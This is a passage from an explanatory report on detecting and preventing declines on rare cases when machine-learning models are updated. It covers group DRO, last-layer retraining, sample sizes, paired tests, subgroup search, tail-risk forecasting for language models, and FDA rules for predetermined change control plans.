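In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group. As it trains, it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence until its loss comes down.

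Last-layer retraining starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. The earlier layers turn a photograph into features, such as the shape of a beak or the presence of water, and the last layer weights those features to produce an answer. The developer then retrains only the last layer, usually on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

### How the weights change the best threshold

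Suppose a hospital's program scores each X-ray and flags a fracture when the score exceeds a threshold. Adults make up 95% of the patients, and the program tends to give children's X-rays lower scores. The hospital considers three thresholds.

| Threshold | Errors, adults | Errors, children | Average error | Average with equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% | **11.0%** | 20% | 30% |
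| 0.4 | 12% | 20% | 12.4% | **16%** | 20% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 17% | 17.0% | 17% | **17%** |

Each objective leads to a different threshold, and the right one depends on how many times more harmful an error is for a child than for an adult. A threshold of 0.5 gives the lowest expected harm if that ratio is below 3.8, 0.4 if it is between 3.8 and about 32, and 0.3 if it is higher. Group DRO leads to 0.3 whatever the ratio, so using it here amounts to assuming that errors on children are at least about 32 times as harmful.

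The conflict exists only because the two groups share a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 for adults and 0.3 for children, the error rates would be 10% and 17%, and the average would be 10.35%, lower than with any single threshold.

### Large gains at little cost

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Fewer than 1% of its training images show blond men, so a model can do well on average by using sex as a clue to hair colour.

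| Training method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points. On CelebA, group DRO did better than last-layer retraining on both measures.

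The loss in average accuracy also depends on how the average is weighted. Jo and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training data, where only 5% of the birds appear over the "wrong" background, compared with half in the Waterbirds test set. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, report that last-layer retraining raised average test accuracy from 84.1% to 92.2%, probably because they averaged over the test images without reweighting them.

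The gain comes from the balance of the held-back data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the size of the minority groups from 5% of the majority groups to equal size. Retraining beat ordinary training only when the held-back set was better balanced than the original training data. Average accuracy stayed about the same on all four benchmarks. This suggests that the ordinary network had already learned to recognise the bird, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background.

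Reweighting examples while training the whole network is less dependable than retraining only one layer. In the same experiments, giving minority groups more weight or sampling them more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CelebA and CivilComments. This is probably because a large network can memorise a few rare examples when it is trained on them repeatedly. Retraining only one layer makes such memorisation much harder.

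Developers of language models can also look for a prompt that improves performance on the group where the model does worst. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found that the gain from choosing the best of many prompts on CivilComments was no larger than chance could produce.

### When the trade-off is real

A shortcut can contain information that the model has no other way to get. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, derive a formula for this. Let $m_1$ measure how clearly the bird's appearance shows its type, $m_2$ how clearly the image shows the background, and τ how much the model relies on the background. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and the situation is otherwise symmetric, accuracy is

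$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z* standard deviations. The sign is plus when the background matches the bird and minus when it doesn't.

When $m_1=m_2=2$ (a moderate level of clarity) and the background matches in 95% of photographs, a model that ignores the background is right 92.1% of the time in both groups. A τ of about 0.55 gives the highest average, 96.0%, with 97.3% accuracy on matching photographs and 71.1% on the others. Switching from the first model to the second would be a tail regression, and avoiding it means accepting a lower average.

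If the bird is much easier to see, with an $m_1$ of 9, a model that ignores the background is already 99.9% accurate, so the shortcut adds almost nothing. An ordinarily trained model may still rely on it, but correcting that barely lowers average accuracy.

Other conflicts can't be removed by retraining a model on the same inputs. A word may be a greeting in one community and an insult in another. If the text doesn't show which community the writer belongs to, any rule for that word will be wrong for one of them. A model that is too simple can create a similar conflict. The lender's straight line in the earlier example can't fit three income levels at once, so giving one level more weight worsens the fit for another. A more flexible model would remove that conflict.

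On the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, worst-group and overall accuracy seem to trade off, at least for methods that adjust only the final step. Gourabathina and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 41.7% accuracy on the worst group and 88.6% overall. Last-layer retraining without group labels raised worst-group accuracy to 75.8% but lowered overall accuracy to 79.1%. Two other methods, one of which simply balances the classes, came within about a percentage point of both figures. This suggests that all three mainly shifted errors from one group to another, as moving a threshold does.

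*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* makes the general argument.

The 2026 paper on property tax assessments notes that if nobody can improve accuracy for the worst-off group, the only way to equalise the groups is to make the others worse. But it also cites researchers who improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting biased data. Group DRO aims to improve results for the worst group rather than to equalise the groups, so making the better-off groups worse helps its objective only if the worst group improves.

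### Separate thresholds instead of new training

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested how much of the problem comes from a shared threshold. Their programs return a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and the threshold determines which labels are included. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right label, and the target is 90%.

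With one shared threshold, an ordinary model's prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the data used to set the threshold, so its shortfall lowered overall coverage by only about one point. Using a separate threshold for each group raised coverage for waterbirds on land to 85% without retraining.

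Across two benchmarks and four kinds of image features, changing the training method shifted worst-group coverage by up to 36 points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds. Training could also solve the problem in the Waterbirds example, where last-layer retraining reached 85% with the shared threshold.

Higher coverage does not mean higher accuracy, however. A set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" always includes the correct label but doesn't help the user choose between them. Separate thresholds increased the average set size for the worst group from 1.08 labels to 1.28 but left the model's single best guess unchanged. Improving that guess required training. When Octadion and colleagues retrained a whole network with group DRO, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 52% to 74%.

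### Known groups and representative examples

Group DRO and balanced retraining need someone to list the groups and label enough cases in each. They also assume that rare cases in training resemble later ones. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption on CelebA by training only on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses.

| Training method | Worst group, original test | Worst group, after the change | Average, original test | Average, after the change |
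|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0% | 56.3% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

Progressive data expansion, which starts from a small balanced set and adds to it in stages, lost almost 35 points on the worst group and less than half a point on average. Its results varied widely between runs, but group DRO also lost nearly 30 points. Jo and colleagues' own method still lost 18 points. It trains on slightly altered versions of each case's features and allows larger alterations in smaller groups, where the examples are less likely to be representative.

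An incomplete list of groups can also do harm. If the hospital listed adult men and adult women but forgot children, group DRO would give children no weight, whereas the ordinary average gives them 5%. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO can leave an omitted group worse off than ordinary training would. But in their experiments on CivilComments, group DRO helped even with only one identity labelled at a time. It classified 63–67% of comments correctly in the worst group across all identities, compared with 48% for ordinary training. The model may use the same shortcut for comments about different identities, so correcting it for one would help the others.

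Developers may not need equal numbers of examples from every group. In Pan and colleagues' theoretical model, perfectly balanced training data gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged equally over the groups, and a tenth of the mixtures they tried reached at least 91.8%. Repeating the same few images to balance the groups can also fail to help. In one artificial version of Waterbirds, this changed worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 36.6%, while repeating them to reach an unequal mixture chosen with the formula raised it to 54.1%. The researchers had picked a case where they expected the formula to do better than balancing.

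Adding data from other sources is riskier. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding patients from any source raised overall accuracy, but nearly every addition lowered accuracy for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". The hospital had only 132 such patients, so chance may explain part of that drop. Across hospitals, raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably help that group.

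### Training without group labels

When nobody has labelled the groups, a program can try to infer them. George, a method first published in 2020, trains an ordinary model, clusters the cases within each class by the model's internal features, and then trains a second model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022, *No Subclass Left Behind*).

If a model's features did not distinguish two subtypes at all, its accuracy would be the same on both, so a difference in accuracy means that the features separate them at least partly. Standard clustering of those features often missed small groups, so the researchers split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded the spurious ones. On four image tasks, George reduced the error rate on the worst subtype by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true labels.

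Sohoni and colleagues also distinguish subtypes that a model gets wrong because they are rare from those it gets wrong because they resemble another class. Extra weight can fix the first problem but not the second. Group DRO treats both the same way, so it may keep adding weight to a group that can't improve, making performance worse on the other groups.

Later methods skip the clusters and give more weight to cases that the first model handles badly. Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, gives each held-back case a weight proportional to

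$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first model gave the correct label and γ sets how strongly the weights favour difficult cases. It then finds the few combinations of features along which the heavily weighted cases vary most, and corrects the model's scores only along those. The restriction matters. On CheXpert, retraining the whole last layer with the same weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 56%, compared with 75% for MARLA.

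| Data set | Ordinary: worst group | Ordinary: average | MARLA: worst group | MARLA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.6% | 95.0% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 72.1% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 88.6% | 75.3% | 79.6% |

On the first three, worst-group accuracy improved with no loss in average accuracy, although the gain on GRACE is within the variation between runs. Other methods of this kind greatly reduced accuracy there. Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra copies of the cases it first got wrong, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93% to 67% and average accuracy from 95% to 75%. A case can be difficult because its label is wrong, and giving it extra weight then teaches the model the mistake.

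MARLA has the same weakness, and it can only use features that the first model has learned. If a network did not learn to detect the faint line of a hairline crack during ordinary training, correcting its final scores won't help, and the developer will have to retrain the earlier layers on more examples of such cracks.

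## Test designs that expose a decline on rare cases

Suppose a hospital's model detects 80% of cases of a rare condition and its replacement detects only 60%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, the hospital needs about 80 cases of the condition for each model. If 0.5% of all cases have the condition, it must test each model on about 16,000 random cases to get that many. Running both models on the same cases or deliberately collecting rare ones can reduce that number, but both methods can mislead if testers choose the cases badly.

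### Sample size and the rule of three

The chance that a test notices a real decline is called its power. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, testing two models on separate cases takes about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\left[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\right]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

rare cases per model, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two models' true accuracies on those cases.

| Fall in accuracy on rare cases | Rare cases per model | Random test cases, if 0.5% are rare |
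|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 16,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 58,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 218,000 |

Halving the size of the fall nearly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. In the earlier example, where detection of hairline cracks fell from 70% to 60%, the hospital would have needed about 350 cracks per model, but it had 50.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures in use. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model with no failures in *n* trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For example, a program that finds all 50 cracks in a test could still miss about 6% of cracks in use.

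Under this rule, very rare outcomes require very large samples. In the moderation example, a million posts contained 100 credible threats. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the posts left up and find no threats, they can conclude only that fewer than about 300 per million remain, which is three times the original rate.

These calculations assume independent cases. A heatwave that breaks records in 500 grid cells is closer to one case than to 500, and ten X-rays of one patient are not ten independent cases.

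### Both models on the same cases

A case that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the flips. If the models are equally good, each flip is like a coin toss. With *d* negative flips and *u* positive ones, the statistic

$$\frac{(d-u)^2}{d+u}$$

exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. When there are only a few flips, testers calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

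How much this helps depends on the number of flips. The table shows three ways for accuracy on rare cases to fall from 80% to 60%.

| Rare cases that go from right to wrong | From wrong to right | Rare cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 37 |
| 25% | 5% | 57 |
| 32% | 12% | 84 |

In the last row, the two models' errors are unrelated, so testing both on the same cases only removes the need for a second set. The saving can be much larger when the decline is small. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75% because 6% of the cases go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 220 rare cases are enough to detect the decline, compared with 1,090 per model if each is tested on separate cases.

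The hospital's net loss of five cracks is not convincing evidence of a decline. Even in the most favourable case, with five negative flips and no positive ones, a result this lopsided would occur by chance one time in 16. If the new model had missed twelve cracks that the old one found, and found seven that the old one missed, the chance would be 36%. In the Norwegian mammography study, by contrast, 58 screen-detected cancers gained the top score and 11 lost it, which gives a statistic of 32.

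Pairing also reduces labeling, often the largest expense. When each answer is either right or wrong, experts need to check only the cases where the models disagree. In the moderation example, the old setting flagged 5,090 posts and the new one flagged 2,060 of those. Reviewers who read the 3,030 posts that only the old setting flagged would find all 30 threats that the new setting stopped catching, whereas a random sample of the posts left up would probably contain none. This design would not find the 10 threats that both settings missed, so it can reveal a tail regression but can't measure the tail gap.

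### Enriched samples

Testers can also deliberately collect extra rare cases, then weight the results to match the population. Suppose rare cases are 0.5% of the population but 20% of a test set, with 400 rare cases and 1,600 common ones. Each case's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its share of the test set, which is 0.025 for rare cases and about 1.24 for common ones. The table applies these weights to the two models from the earlier cost example.

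| | Common cases right | Rare cases right | Accuracy on the enriched set | Weighted back to the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 80% | 88.0% | 89.95% |
| New model | 92% | 60% | 85.6% | 91.84% |

The ranking reverses. An unweighted score on this test set treats a rare error as about 50 times as important as a common one, which may or may not be close to the truth. Testers who want that weighting should choose it openly rather than get it by accident from how they built the test set.

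The source of the rare cases can bias the comparison. If the hospital gathers fractures from the old program's alarms, the old program will have found every one of them, and any replacement will look worse. Gathering them from complaints about missed fractures creates the opposite bias, because the old program will have found none of them. Cases should come from a source that involves neither program, such as later scans. The mammography study met this condition because radiologists and later diagnoses had identified the cancers before either version of the program read the images.

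When no such route exists, testers can use a model's scores to pick suspicious cases, provided they know each case's chance of selection. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes this as importance sampling, in which testers test more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then reweight the results to match the original mix of inputs.

The estimate is right on average but can vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose the platform's new setting leaves up 40 threats, 30 of them among the 10,000 most suspicious remaining posts. Reviewers read half of those 10,000 posts, so each threat they find there counts as two. They also read 5,000 of the other 988,000, so each threat they find there counts as about 198. They will find about 15 threats in the first group, which count as 30. In the second group, they will find none about 95% of the time and report a total near 30. The other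 5% of the time, they will usually find one and report about 228.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that importance sampling also means causing many failures on purpose. That is harmless for an X-ray program running on stored images, but it may be dangerous for an AI agent that can take real actions.

### Faults of worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy subgroup scores, so it is a less natural summary of them than it seems. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% in every group, the average of the lowest group score is roughly as follows:

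| Test cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 71% | 65% |
| 500 | 79% | 77% | 75% |

With 100 groups of 50 cases each, the model appears to have a 15-point tail gap that doesn't exist. Splitting groups more finely can also lower the true minimum, because a group's accuracy is the average of its parts, and at least one part must be at or below that average. Worst-group scores from studies that define groups differently therefore aren't comparable.

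The number of groups can also change which training method looks best. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) combined photographs of objects, plants and animals with different artistic styles to create 4,800 groups. Increasing the variety of groups changed the ranking of the methods they compared. They propose choosing a model's settings by its accuracy on several of the worst groups instead of a single one, and report that this improved final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.

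Leaving out small groups makes the minimum more stable, but these may be the rare cases that the test was meant to protect.

### An audit that flags more than half of its reruns

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows how many false alarms a sensitive test can produce. Tomar trained models on US census surveys to predict outcomes such as income and employment, comparing ordinary training with four methods meant to reduce differences between groups. Whenever a method narrowed a gap between races or sexes by at least one percentage point, he checked whether it had made things worse for groups defined by both, such as Black women. He counted a hidden regression if a gap between these groups widened by at least one point or if worst-group accuracy fell by at least half a point.

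The check found a hidden regression in 69.9% of cases. But it also found one in 55.0% of cases when Tomar compared two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The rate for three of the four methods together was 46.9%, lower than for the reruns.

The half-point limit explains much of this. The typical combined group had 161 test cases, so a single changed prediction moved its accuracy by 0.6 points, enough to trigger the alarm. Worst-group accuracy fell by at least half a point in 42% of the comparisons between reruns.

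One method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise their error rates, stood out because the check flagged it in 94.2% of cases. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but in balanced accuracy, which weights the two possible answers equally, the fall was only 3.2 points. Much of the 13.3-point drop reflected a different choice of threshold, because this method maximised balanced accuracy while the others aimed at plain accuracy.

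The whole population also lost 13.3 points of accuracy, or 5.7 points of balanced accuracy. The worst-off group lost no more than everyone else, so this is not a tail regression. An auditor would rarely have approved these models, because only 1.7% of the flagged method's cases came within a point of ordinary training's accuracy. Among those cases, the rate of hidden regressions was 61.7%, which is too close to 55.0% to distinguish the two.

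Balanced accuracy doesn't make the loss harmless, though. People receive decisions at the threshold in use, so they are harmed if a new threshold wrongly refuses more people in their group. Like plain accuracy, balanced accuracy weights misses and false alarms without regard to their actual consequences, so a tester should report the two separately.

The most useful lesson is to measure a test's false-alarm rate before trusting its alarms. A developer can retrain the old model with a new seed, compare the two copies using the same rules, and treat a decline in the new model as evidence only if it is larger than the usual difference between copies. Tomar's reruns also drew different samples of the survey data, so retraining on identical data would give a lower baseline. A decline within the noise isn't necessarily harmless, because with 161 people in a group, a real fall of five points could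 easily go unnoticed.

### Automated subgroup search

The methods so far require someone to name the rare cases first, but automated search does not. Like the clustering used on X-rays, it finds groups of similar cases with unusually many errors, and a person then inspects those groups. A program can group cases by recorded attributes, such as a patient's age, or by the model's internal features.

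Searching many groups for the ones where a model does worst creates false alarms. If a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 cases and the model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them, the model will typically score about 60% on the worst group. Testers can guard against this by searching half of the data and measuring accuracy for the groups they find on the other half, where a group that looked bad by chance should return to about 80%. The subgroup ranking in the clinical study described earlier failed this kind of check.

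How often these searches find real failures is unclear. On medical images, clustering revealed the problem with chest drains but missed degenerative joint disease.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the groups easier to interpret. Hospitals often lack a record of a patient's age or the camera used, so the paper's four-step method, CAPRA, estimates such attributes from the image itself.

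1. Train a program to predict each attribute, such as age bracket or image quality, from the image.
2. Use a small set of images with known attributes to correct the predicted probabilities.
3. Measure how accurate the diagnostic model is within each predicted group.
4. Give most weight to attributes that the program predicts reliably and that are linked to large differences in accuracy.

On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups agreed with the true values of the most important attribute, age bracket, for 83% of images, compared with about 37% for two clustering methods. On photographs of skin lesions, agreement was 82% for CAPRA and at most 29% for the clustering methods. On chest X-rays, however, the better clustering method reached 84%, compared with 71% for CAPRA. Knowing the attributes of only 2–5% of the retinal images provided most of the benefit on that dataset.

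Despite good agreement, CAPRA's estimates of the harm were poor. With the true attributes, the accuracy gap between groups was 4.9 points on retinal images, 33.4 on skin lesions and 6.3 on chest X-rays. With CAPRA's groups, the gaps were 19.0, 10.8 and 22.5. The method overstated the retinal and X-ray gaps more than threefold and understated the skin lesion gap by about two thirds. It may help show where to collect real labels, but its figures can't replace them.

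CAPRA also searches only along attributes that someone has listed, so it would not find chest drains unless a developer had included them. It sets aside groups with too few images. Like most such methods, it looks for tail gaps within a single model. To find a tail regression, a developer would have to search the cases where the old and new models disagree.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

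A language model that answers billions of questions can fail in ways that a thousand-question test will not show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk of such failures from near-failures. Because a model's answers vary, a question that once produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The paper estimates that chance for every test question and studies how the largest values grow as the number of questions rises.

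The method converts each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier questions. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one question in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, suggests that for large *n*

$$\log\frac1n\approx a\,Q(n)+b .$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

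For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks it by another quarter.

| Number of questions | Chance of failure for the riskiest question |
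|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5% |

The researchers tested the method on two 2024 Anthropic models and their base versions, using questions that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, some with as few as 100 test questions, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

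In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than judging whether thousands of answers are useful to a criminal. But a real attacker could succeed with other wording.

The forecast also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, which won't be true if users invent a new kind of attack. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen questions, but the unseen set was only about twice the size of the test set, which made the test easier in one respect. It also shows how quickly small risks add up. If one question in 10,000 is dangerous, a set of 10,000 random questions has a 63% chance of containing at least one dangerous question.

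Forecasts depend on the shape assumed for the tail. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) uses the same theory to estimate how often a search system will confuse the right result with a wrong one. For each search, it fits a curve to the highest 5% of 4,000 similarity scores. It rules out curves with no upper limit, because similarity scores have a maximum. For storm losses or the size of loan defaults, the right limit is much less obvious.

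Extrapolating from weaker storms would not have revealed that the weather models trained without strong hurricanes failed at Category 5, because they forecast Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the full models did. Extrapolation is also an imprecise way to compare an old model with a new one. If its risk estimates are often wrong by a factor of five or ten, they can't reliably show that an update has doubled the risk.

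### A release rule

A developer who wants to avoid a decline on rare cases has to decide what would count as one before seeing the results. A workable rule has five parts.

1. Name the rare cases in advance and say how testers will find them.
2. For each kind, set a non-inferiority margin, the largest decline that would be acceptable.
3. Weight each error by its cost and compare the total cost of the two models.
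4. Run the old and new models side by side on live cases, with only the old one making decisions, and have experts review the disagreements.
5. Keep checking after release, and keep the old model ready in case it has to return.

The margin puts the burden of proof on the new model. A common alternative is to release a model unless a test finds a significant decline, but a test with ten rare cases would almost never find one. Under a non-inferiority rule with margin *m*, the new model passes only if

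$$\frac{u-d}{n}-1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{u+d}}{n}>-m ,$$

which means that even a pessimistic reading of the data puts the decline within the margin. In the mammography study, 23 of 200 interval cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the left side is −7.2 points. Version 2.1 would pass with a margin of ten points and fail with a margin of five.

Failing would mean only that the data can't rule out that the update is worse. If the two versions were equal and flips stayed as common, a screening programme would need about 740 interval cancers for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. At the rate in the Norwegian data, that means about 430,000 examinations. Many developers don't have that much data and will have to accept a wider margin or pool cases from several hospitals.

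The relative harm of rare and common errors can help to set the margin. In the earlier example, the new model gained two points on common cases, and a rare error did 100 times as much harm as a common one. A four-point decline on rare cases would cancel that gain, so a margin above four points could allow a release that increases total harm. The new model lost 20 points on rare cases. A developer might choose a smaller margin if the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit.

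Requiring a new model to pass a separate check for every type of rare case becomes very strict when the list is long. If the new model is exactly as good as the old one and has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Developers can instead name a few groups where errors are most harmful, test those with enough cases, and use poor results on the other groups to prompt expert review. Functional tests can help identify what needs review, as can the threshold-weighted scores used for extreme weather when records are few.

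Monitoring after release can't replace testing before it. A hospital that sees ten hairline cracks a month needs eight months to collect 80, and by then a program that has become 20 percentage points worse at finding them will have missed 16 more than the old program would have. The hospital may also not learn of a missed crack until the patient comes back. Running the old program in the background for the first few months would help, because the hospital could send each case where the two programs disagree to a radiologist the same day.

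Small declines can also accumulate. If each of five updates lowers the score on rare cases by three points, each passes a test that allows a five-point drop from the previous version, but the last version scores 15 points below the original. Developers should also compare each new version with a fixed early one.

### What regulators ask

US rules for medical AI contain several parts of such a release rule. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. It can then make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change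 Control Plan*, in August 2025.

A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a modification protocol, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The protocol sets out the test methods and the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer must define in advance. In slides for a January 2025 webinar, the FDA says the assessment should compare the device after each change with the unmodified device and discuss the cumulative effect of all the changes, which guards against a series of small declines.

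The slides give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan lets the manufacturer make the software faster as long as sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above a set level. That level resembles a non-inferiority margin, but it applies to all lesions together. The software could get worse at recognising one rare, aggressive type and still satisfy the plan, unless the manufacturer had set a separate limit for that type.

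The FDA also says that test data should typically represent the intended patients, including by age, sex, race and severity of disease, and should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. A representative sample gives a fair estimate of average accuracy but contains few rare cases. A second test set enriched with rare cases would make up for this shortage.

The guidance is not binding, and change control plans are optional. The guidance also explains when a modification still triggers a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other countries may follow a similar approach. In August 2026 the IMDRF, an international group of regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It lists principles for agencies writing their own rules, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details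 key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency plans to complete it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

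Rules in other fields can leave out the smallest groups. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit covering sex, race and combinations of the two. As Tomar points out, the city's rules let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from each group, so it also doesn't show whether a new version makes more mistakes than the old one.

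### Matching the test to the cause

No single design covers every cause of failure, and the cheapest ones work only for rare cases that someone has already named.

| Cause | Design that reveals it | What the design misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases count for little in the average | Score them separately, with both models on the same cases | Rare cases that nobody named | About 40 to 80 rare cases for a 20-point fall, hundreds for a 5-point fall |
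| Training on squared error blurs storms | Score storm intensity separately | Errors in the reference data | Low, since the forecasts already exist |
| The training data contains no comparable extremes | Withhold severe cases and retrain | How well the finished model will do | Several training runs for each data set |
| A broad label hides a dangerous subtype | Relabel the test set, or search for subgroups and confirm them on new cases | Subtypes that no expert lists and no feature separates | Expert time |
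| An update moves errors to new cases | Review the cases where old and new models disagree | Cases that both models get wrong | Running two models and labelling the disagreements |
| The model relies on a misleading word or background | Write short tests of one ability at a time | How often the failure occurs in real use | Writing and checking the test cases |
| Economic or other conditions change | Test on years with different conditions | A crisis unlike any in the data | Years of old data with known outcomes |
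| A few cases carry most of the loss | Weight errors by cost | Declines hidden by chance, since a few cases decide the score | Several years of results |
| Failures are too rare to appear in a test | Extrapolate from near-failures | Failures with a new cause | Estimating a failure probability for every test question |
| Chance differences look like a decline (a false alarm) | Compare two retrained copies of the old model | Real declines smaller than the noise | At least one extra training run |
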